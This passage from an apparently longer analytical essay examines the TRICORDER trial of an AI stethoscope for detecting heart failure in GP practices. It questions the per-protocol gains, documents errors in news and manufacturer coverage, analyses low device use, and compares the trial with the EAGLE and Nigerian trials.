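Researchers can look for hidden differences between the groups by comparing how often each is diagnosed with a condition that the device cannot detect. If the examined patients also received more new diagnoses of anaemia or chronic lung disease, which both cause breathlessness, the likely reason would be how GPs chose which patients to examine. The abstract does not mention such a check.

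### Shorter time to diagnosis

Examined patients also received their diagnoses sooner than the matched controls. Dougherty mentioned this to Hinze, and Pillay reports that it held for all three conditions. Neither says how much sooner, or from what date the researchers measured.

The recorded time to diagnosis depends heavily on the starting date. Suppose the count begins on 1 March for two patients, at the AI examination for one and at a consultation for her control. She is there because she is breathless, and a specialist diagnoses heart failure on 12 April. Her control is there about a sore knee. He becomes breathless in July, sees his GP about it on 1 August and is diagnosed with heart failure on 12 September. Each waited six weeks after reporting breathlessness, but the recorded times are six weeks and 28 weeks.

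The device could also have saved time by prompting a GP to order the blood test at a patient's first visit instead of the third. Measuring from the first recorded symptom in both groups would test this better. Pillay goes further, writing that the device found disease in patients "who would otherwise have waited for a crisis". The matched comparison can't establish that, because nobody knows when those patients would have been diagnosed without the device.

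### Whether the researchers planned this comparison

In the main text of the protocol, Kelshiker and colleagues planned to compare the groups by intention to treat and mentioned neither a per-protocol analysis nor matched controls. Their registry entry also describes only a comparison of the randomised groups.

The investigators planned to attach each AI reading to the patient's health record. They expected this to allow "robust measurement of associations between diagnostic outcomes and use" of the device, so an analysis of the examined patients was foreseeable. But the patient-level analysis they specified was narrower. It would look for associations between the algorithms' predictions and particular diagnosis codes in patients with an abnormal heart failure reading. This could show how often the matching diagnosis followed a positive reading, and so whether the algorithms were at least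 identifying the right patients.

Advance planning matters because a matched comparison involves many choices. Researchers must decide which characteristics to include, how close two scores must be, which consultations qualify someone as a control and when follow-up begins. Each choice can change the ratio, and researchers who choose after seeing the data may unintentionally favour options that produce a larger effect.

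There is no sign that the TRICORDER team did this, and they may have set out the method in a later analysis plan. They knew the technique well, since several of them had used propensity matching on the same database for their 2023 survival study. But the randomised comparison was the one they had publicly committed to in advance.

### How the gains became public first

The public heard about the gains five months before the randomised result. Patrik Bächtiger presented the trial at the European Society of Cardiology's congress in Madrid (29 August to 1 September 2025), which listed his talk alongside other trials of AI. The BBC ran its story on 30 August, according to PSL Hub (2025), a patient safety site. Kelshiker and colleagues published the full paper on 28 January 2026.

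Lumley identifies the Madrid analysis as the per-protocol one and points out that the trial had already finished by then, so "all that differs is the analysis". The trial's dates support this, since the last practice joined in May 2024 and its twelve months ended in May 2025.

The BBC, Galvin and Digital Health all reported the gains in 2025, but none mentioned that detection had not risen across the practices as randomised. A reader of any of the three would have concluded that the trial had succeeded, although Galvin and Digital Health warned about false alarms and falling use. The BBC did explain that the researchers compared patients from 96 surgeries with patients from 109 others.

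The manufacturer, Eko Health (2025), went further in a release dated 9 September, calling TRICORDER one of the largest randomised evaluations of AI in routine care and then giving the three ratios as though randomisation had produced them. Diagnostics World (2025), a trade publication, stated outright that results from the randomised evaluation showed a significant increase in detection, but the randomised comparison showed no such increase.

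When the paper appeared, Medcalf reported the randomised result before the gains and used the word "associated" for the gains. But Medcalf also wrote that they occurred when doctors used the device "as intended", a phrase Eko had used in September. The phrase suggests that other doctors used the device wrongly, although the trial left its use to clinicians' judgement. NIHR Imperial BRC also gave the randomised result, but attributed the gains to the technology itself.

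Eko Health's *The Lancet Publishes TRICORDER Study* (2026) did not mention the randomised result. It quoted Nicholas Peters, the trial's senior investigator, as saying the findings affirm that AI can "improve population-level outcomes". The randomised comparison measured detection across whole practice populations, which did not improve.

| Source | Date | Wording of the gains | Gave the randomised result? |
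|---|---|---|---|
| BBC | August 2025 | "more likely to have it detected" | No |
| Eko Health | September 2025 | "increased dramatically" | No |
| Medcalf, for Imperial | January 2026 | "associated with" | Yes |
| NIHR Imperial BRC | 2026 | "detected these cardiovascular conditions faster and more frequently" | Yes |
| Eko Health | January 2026 | "detection increased" | No |

Lumley credits the researchers and *The Lancet* with putting the randomised analysis first in the paper, but he gives the journal much less credit for promoting the paper under a headline saying that AI stethoscopes "show promise". Medcalf's article for Imperial, based on the journal's press materials, has nearly the same headline.

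### Common errors in the coverage

Several reports understate the heart failure ratio. Medcalf wrote that examined patients had "nearly twice" as many new heart failure cases, and NDTV's *AI-Enabled Stethoscopes May Boost Diagnosis Of Heart Diseases* repeated this. The published ratio is 2.33, which is more than double. "Nearly twice" fits the valve disease ratio of 1.92, so someone may have confused the two ratios.

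National Health Executive attributed the gains to practices that used the device as recommended. But the researchers compared individual patients, so a practice that used the device only a few times could still have contributed patients to the examined group.

Both Digital Health articles attribute the 12,725 examinations to all of the trial's surgeries, but they took place only in the 96 that had the device. The figure counts examinations, so the number of patients may be lower if clinicians examined some people more than once. Digital Health's 2026 article also dates the *Lancet* paper to January 2025, a year too early.

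The 1.5 million patients were all the people registered with the practices, most of whom were neither ill nor examined with the device, but Galvin described all of them as having symptoms of heart failure. *BMJ Open* had published the trial's protocol, which contains no results, but Stabile (2025) reported for Fox News in *Dangerous heart conditions detected in seconds with AI stethoscope* that the results had appeared in BMJ journals.

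NDTV also wrongly credited the trial to "a team of Spanish researchers" and named Sergio Cinza-Sanjurjo, of the University of Santiago de Compostela, as its corresponding author. National Herald's *AI-enabled stethoscopes may boost diagnosis of heart diseases* made the same mistake. Researchers at Imperial College London and Imperial College Healthcare NHS Trust led TRICORDER, with Kelshiker and Bächtiger as joint first authors and Peters as senior author. The remarks attributed to Cinza-Sanjurjo are about AI in primary care generally, so they may come from a commentary on the trial. NDTV took its story from a syndicated feed, which could explain how the error spread.

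## How much the device was used, and whether low use explains the gap

The trial team attributed the lack of a rise in heart failure diagnoses mainly to low use. In Imperial's statement, Medcalf wrote that many physicians did not use the stethoscope consistently, and NIHR Imperial BRC gave the same explanation. This explanation implies that the device works and that detection would have risen if doctors had used it more. Part of that claim can be tested against the published figures on use.

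### How often clinicians used it

Kelshiker and colleagues report 12,725 examinations in the 96 device practices, at most one for every 55 registered patients. Practices averaged about 133 each over the year, or 11 a month. The 972 clinicians averaged 13 each, or one every four weeks. At that rate, a full-time GP who sees 30 patients a day, Pillay's figure for a busy GP, would use the device about once every 600 patients.

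Average use was well above the level planned in the protocol, although the team later blamed low use for the result. Kelshiker and colleagues had expected each practice to use the device on 60 patients a year and had set an alarm level of five recordings a month. Average use was more than double both figures.

Use was very uneven across practices, which the average doesn't show. Five practices made 34% of all recordings, and one of them made nearly a fifth, according to Pillay's essay rather than the abstract. The table converts these shares into numbers of recordings, taking "nearly a fifth" as 19%.

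| | Recordings in the year | Per practice per month |
|---|---|---|
| Busiest practice | about 2,400 | 200 |
| Next four practices | about 1,900 | 40 |
| Other 91 practices | about 8,400 | 8 |
| All 96 practices | 12,725 | 11 |

Even the other 91 practices averaged more than five recordings a month, but use fell sharply over time, so many of them must have been well below that average. Pillay reports that nearly 40% of practices had stopped using the device by month 12. Digital Health reports that 70% had stopped or used it infrequently, and Euronews reports that 70% had stopped using it regularly. The two percentages are compatible, since about 38 of the 96 practices had stopped, about 29 used the device rarely and about 29 still used it regularly.

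The protocol's alarm was badly suited to this pattern because it depended on the average across all the device practices. With 96 practices, it would go off when the total fell below 480 recordings a month. The five busiest practices together made about 360 a month, so the other 91 could have averaged little more than one recording a month each without triggering it.

The skew also affects the comparison of examined patients. If the patients the researchers could link to health records came from the same mix of practices, about a fifth were from a single practice, and the reported gains partly reflect how that practice's doctors referred patients and coded diagnoses.

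### Why clinicians stopped

The researchers asked clinicians what helped or hindered their use of the device. According to Pillay, the most common complaint was that it did not fit into how they already worked. It had no link to the electronic patient record, so clinicians had to enter results by hand. Some also struggled to get a clean signal. When the researchers asked what would most increase use, clinicians ranked a link to patient records above financial incentives. Kelshiker, quoted by Medcalf, said the device "added extra steps to routine care".

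To use the device, a clinician needed the app open on their own smartphone and the phone connected to the stethoscope. They then had to make the 15-second recording, read the result and type it into the record. The team paired phones with stethoscopes at a single training visit, so anyone who joined the practice later would have had to pair their phone separately.

After the interim review, the steering committee could have called for a link to patient records, but it may have had no reason to because average use was probably above the alarm level.

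Clinicians may also have stopped because the device seldom helped them. By the rough estimate in the previous section, about six in every 1,000 examined patients received a new heart failure diagnosis. A clinician who examined 13 patients a year would see one such diagnosis about every 13 years, or one of any of the three conditions about every three years. Some of those patients would have been diagnosed without the device. Two-thirds of the heart failure alerts were also wrong. Linking the device to patient records would make it easier to use but would not make it helpful more often.

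Examining patients at higher risk might help. Dannii Dougherty of Australia's National Heart Foundation suggested to Hinze that practices target the device at these patients and integrate it into their record systems.

### How much a real benefit would have raised the total

The 12,725 examinations covered at most 1.8% of the 701,933 patients registered with the device practices. A benefit confined to so few people could easily disappear in the total. The size of the expected rise is:

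rise = *p* × *k* × (*R* − 1)

Here *p* is the share of registered patients whom clinicians examined with the device. *k* is those patients' chance of a heart failure diagnosis without the device, relative to the average registered patient's. *R* is the factor by which the device multiplies their chance of a diagnosis.

The table applies the formula to a group of practices that would have made 1,000 diagnoses without the device. It uses the reported ratio of 2.33 and then 1.28, the lower end of its confidence interval.

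| | Examined patients at average risk | Examined patients at five times average risk |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses among examined patients without the device | 18 | 91 |
| The same patients, if the device multiplies detection by 2.33 | 42 | 211 |
| Rise across all patients | 2.4% | 12% |
| The same patients, if the device multiplies detection by 1.28 | 23 | 116 |
| Rise across all patients | 0.5% | 2.5% |

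In the randomised comparison, the rate ratio was 0.94 and the upper end of its confidence interval was 1.02, a rise of 2%. If the true rise were 12%, chance would produce a ratio of 0.94 or lower in fewer than one in 10,000 trials. The result therefore contradicts the combination of a 2.33-fold effect and patients at five times the average risk.

A rise of 2.4% is only just above the interval's upper limit. If the true rise were 2.4%, a ratio of 0.94 or lower would occur in about 1 in 40 trials, compared with 1 in 13 if the device had no effect. The result is therefore weak evidence against a rise of 2.4%, or against the 2.5% in the bottom row. A rise of 0.5% is inside the interval.

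These predictions assume that every examination was of a different patient and that every patient had a full year in which to benefit. Clinicians may have examined some people twice, and a patient examined in the tenth month had only two months left to receive a diagnosis, so both assumptions make the predicted rises too large. The formula also assumes that the ratio found in the linked half of examined patients holds for the other half, and that the training and guideline did nothing for patients who were not examined. If GPs became more alert to heart failure in general, the rise should have been larger than predicted.

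### What this implies for low use and for confounding

The examined patients' risk is the hardest input to estimate. The comment on StatsChat that they were older and less healthy suggests their risk was above average, but the matched comparison gives little evidence that it was five times the average. At that risk, a 2.33-fold effect would mean they were diagnosed at nearly 12 times the average rate. With so many diagnoses, the confidence interval around 2.33 would probably have been much narrower than 1.28 to 4.26.

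The estimate of six diagnoses per 1,000 examined patients, based on the width of that interval, is about 2.5 times the rate across the control practices. The device, the choice of which patients to examine, or both could explain the difference.

| Explanation for the higher rate | Examined patients' risk without the device, relative to average | Effect of the device | Rise across all patients |
|---|---|---|---|
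| Almost all due to the device | 1.1 | 2.33 | 2.6% |
| Mostly due to the choice of patients | 2.0 | 1.28 | 1.0% |
| Entirely due to the choice of patients | 2.5 | 1.00 | 0% |

The true number of diagnoses could be higher, because the estimate does not account for similarities between patients at the same practice. If the true number were double the estimate, the first two rises would be about 5% and 2%. The trial had a good chance of detecting a rise only if it was about 13% or more, so it could not reliably have distinguished between these explanations.

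Low use is therefore enough to explain why the trial found no rise in detection, even if the device more than doubled it in the people examined. But the trial would probably have given a similar result if the device had done nothing and GPs had used it on sicker patients. Although low use removes an argument against the reported gains, confounding is still as likely to explain them as it was before the calculation. Pillay concludes that the gap between the technology's potential and its results is "almost entirely an implementation problem", but that conclusion depends on the matched comparison having measured the device's true effect.

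Calling the problem "low use" is also slightly misleading, because the trial would have fallen far short of its target even if practices had used the stethoscope as planned. The protocol expected each practice to examine 60 patients a year, or 0.8% of an average list. With a 2.33-fold increase in diagnoses among those patients, total diagnoses would have risen by 1.1% if they were at average risk and by 5.5% if they were at five times average risk. The protocol's target was a 27% rise. The rise would have been small because the researchers counted diagnoses among everyone on the list.

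To reach 27% with patients at average risk, clinicians would have had to examine about a fifth of all registered patients, or nearly 1,500 per practice per year. That is eleven times as many as they did examine. Better integration might increase use considerably, but an elevenfold increase is a lot to expect. Fewer examinations would be enough if GPs picked patients at higher risk, though they probably examined many of the most obvious candidates already.

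Comparing practices could provide further evidence. In the protocol, Kelshiker and colleagues planned to look for a relationship between how much each practice used the device and how many diagnoses it made, but the abstract gives no result for this analysis. The busiest practice made enough recordings to cover a third of an average list. If the recorded patients were at average risk and the device multiplied detection among them by 2.33, the practice's yearly heart failure diagnoses would rise from about 14 to 20. A rise in the practice's total would be harder to attribute to the choice of patients, since the total includes everyone. But a single practice's count can change by six from one year to the next by chance, and practices that use a new device heavily may differ from others in many ways.

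### The US trial: AI added to a test patients were already having

The US trial of 120 primary care teams is called EAGLE (ECG AI-Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction). Yao, Rushlow and colleagues published it in *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (2021). Its patients had no history of heart failure and had a standard twelve-lead ECG during routine care between August 2019 and March 2020.

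*Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* reports that the software analysed every patient's ECG in both groups but showed the results only to clinicians in the AI group. When a result was positive, the clinician received an email suggesting an echocardiogram, and a report appeared in the patient's electronic record. *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction* reports that clinicians who neither ordered the scan nor gave a reason for declining received further emails.

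Doctors diagnosed a low ejection fraction in 2.1% of the AI group and 1.6% of the usual-care group. The software flagged 6% of patients. Among these, 19.5% received a diagnosis in the AI group and 14.5% in the usual-care group. The flagged patients account for roughly 0.3 of the 0.5 percentage point difference between the groups. The rest may be due to chance or to clinicians paying more attention to the condition in general.

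The alerts mainly changed which patients had echocardiograms. Clinicians ordered them for 49.6% of flagged patients in the AI group, compared with 38.1% of flagged patients under usual care. Across all patients, the figures were 19.2% and 18.2%, a difference that chance could explain. *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* reports that in a later hospital trial, alerts instead worked chiefly by leading ward doctors to consult cardiologists about high-risk patients.

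In EAGLE, the software ran on every ECG, so Pillay's phrase "near-complete uptake" is true of the software, but clinicians acted on its results much less consistently. Despite the emails, half of the flagged patients in the AI group had no echocardiogram. AuntMinnie's *AI recommendations lead to more diagnoses of low LVEF* describes a later analysis of 165 of the trial's clinicians. Only 41 were classed as high adopters, based on whether they ordered a scan within three months of an alert. Rushlow told Mayo Clinic that the clinicians most likely to follow the advice tended to have less experience with complex patients.

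### The Nigerian trial: every woman examined and scanned

The Nigerian trial concerned peripartum cardiomyopathy, a weakening of the heart muscle late in pregnancy or in the months after birth. Nigeria has the highest reported incidence in the world, at 1 in 96 deliveries. Doctors can easily miss the condition because pregnancy causes similar symptoms.

*Artificial intelligence guided screening for cardiomyopathies in an obstetric population* (Adedinsewo, Morales-Lara and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that randomised 1,232 pregnant or recently pregnant women at six hospitals and analysed the 1,195 who completed a first visit. At that visit, women in the AI group had stethoscope recordings from several positions, a twelve-lead ECG and an echocardiogram. They had further AI tests at up to six later visits. The control group received usual care plus an ECG, but no AI prediction of a weak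 heart.

The stethoscope detected an ejection fraction below 50%, confirmed by a scan, in 24 of 587 women (4.1%). Usual care identified 12 of 608 (2.0%), giving an odds ratio of 2.12 (95% confidence interval 1.05 to 4.27). With one fewer case in the AI group, the lower end of that interval would have been almost exactly 1. Two versions of the AI that used the twelve-lead ECG identified 20 and 18 women in the same group, and neither result was statistically significant.

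At the first visit, scans showed that 23 of the women in the AI group who had usable recordings had an ejection fraction below 50%, and the stethoscope flagged 22 of them. If the condition was equally common in the control group, about 24 women there had it, and usual care had recognised 11, or about half. The stethoscope also flagged 100 women whose hearts were pumping normally, so 18% of its positive results were correct.

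The researchers had arranged a scan for every woman in the AI group, so none of those positive results could go unchecked. In a GP's surgery, some patients with positive results would never be scanned. If only half of the flagged women had been scanned, as in EAGLE, and usual care had found half of the remaining cases, the AI group would have had about 18 diagnoses instead of 24. Its advantage over usual care would have been half as large.

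### Why the earlier trials found more disease

The three trials differed at each stage between a patient's arrival and a diagnosis.

| | EAGLE | Nigerian trial | TRICORDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| How patients came to have the AI test | Automatically, with a routine ECG | Researchers tested every woman | A GP chose to use the device |
| Share of the AI group tested | All 11,573 | All 587 | At most 1.8% of 701,933 |
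| Scan after a positive result | Clinician decided; 49.6% had one | Every woman had one | Clinician decided, usually after a blood test |
| Cases found under usual care | 1.6% in 90 days | 2.0% during the study | 0.23% in a year |

The clinicians' complaints and the fall in use after the first months support Pillay's view that integration explains the contrast between EAGLE and TRICORDER. But the Nigerian researchers found more disease with a separate stethoscope because their study required staff to use it. Integration is one way to make sure the test happens, but the dementia trial described by Jain and colleagues showed that it does not guarantee more diagnoses.

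The choice of patients matters too. Nigerian women around the time of birth have a high risk of the condition, and people having an ECG are more likely than others to have heart disease. In each earlier trial, the same entry rules applied to every group, so choosing these patients made a real difference between the groups easier to see but cannot have created a false one.

The headline results probably differ mostly because of how the researchers counted patients and cases. The AI tested about as many people in EAGLE's AI group (11,573) as in TRICORDER (at most 12,725). EAGLE's AI group had one extra diagnosis for every 200 people tested. The same yield in TRICORDER would have added about 64 diagnoses to the 1,342 that the device practices made. That is a rise of about 5%, too small for the trial to detect reliably. TRICORDER could therefore have missed an effect that was clear in EAGLE,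 though the upper limit of 2% suggests that the stethoscope's yield was somewhat lower.

The earlier trials also had the advantage of counting only what their algorithms detect, a low ejection fraction, and EAGLE counted diagnoses for only 90 days. A diagnosis that an alert brings forward by six months adds a case to the 90-day count but does not change a twelve-month total.

Integration probably has more to do with why TRICORDER's clinicians tested so few of their patients. It also gave EAGLE an advantage in measurement, because patients in both of its groups had an ECG. Yao and colleagues could therefore compare everyone tested with an equivalent group whose doctors did not see the AI result. TRICORDER had no such group. The researchers could have created one by giving the control practices the same stethoscopes with the AI results hidden, although those GPs would have had to make the effort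 to use a device that gave them no new information.
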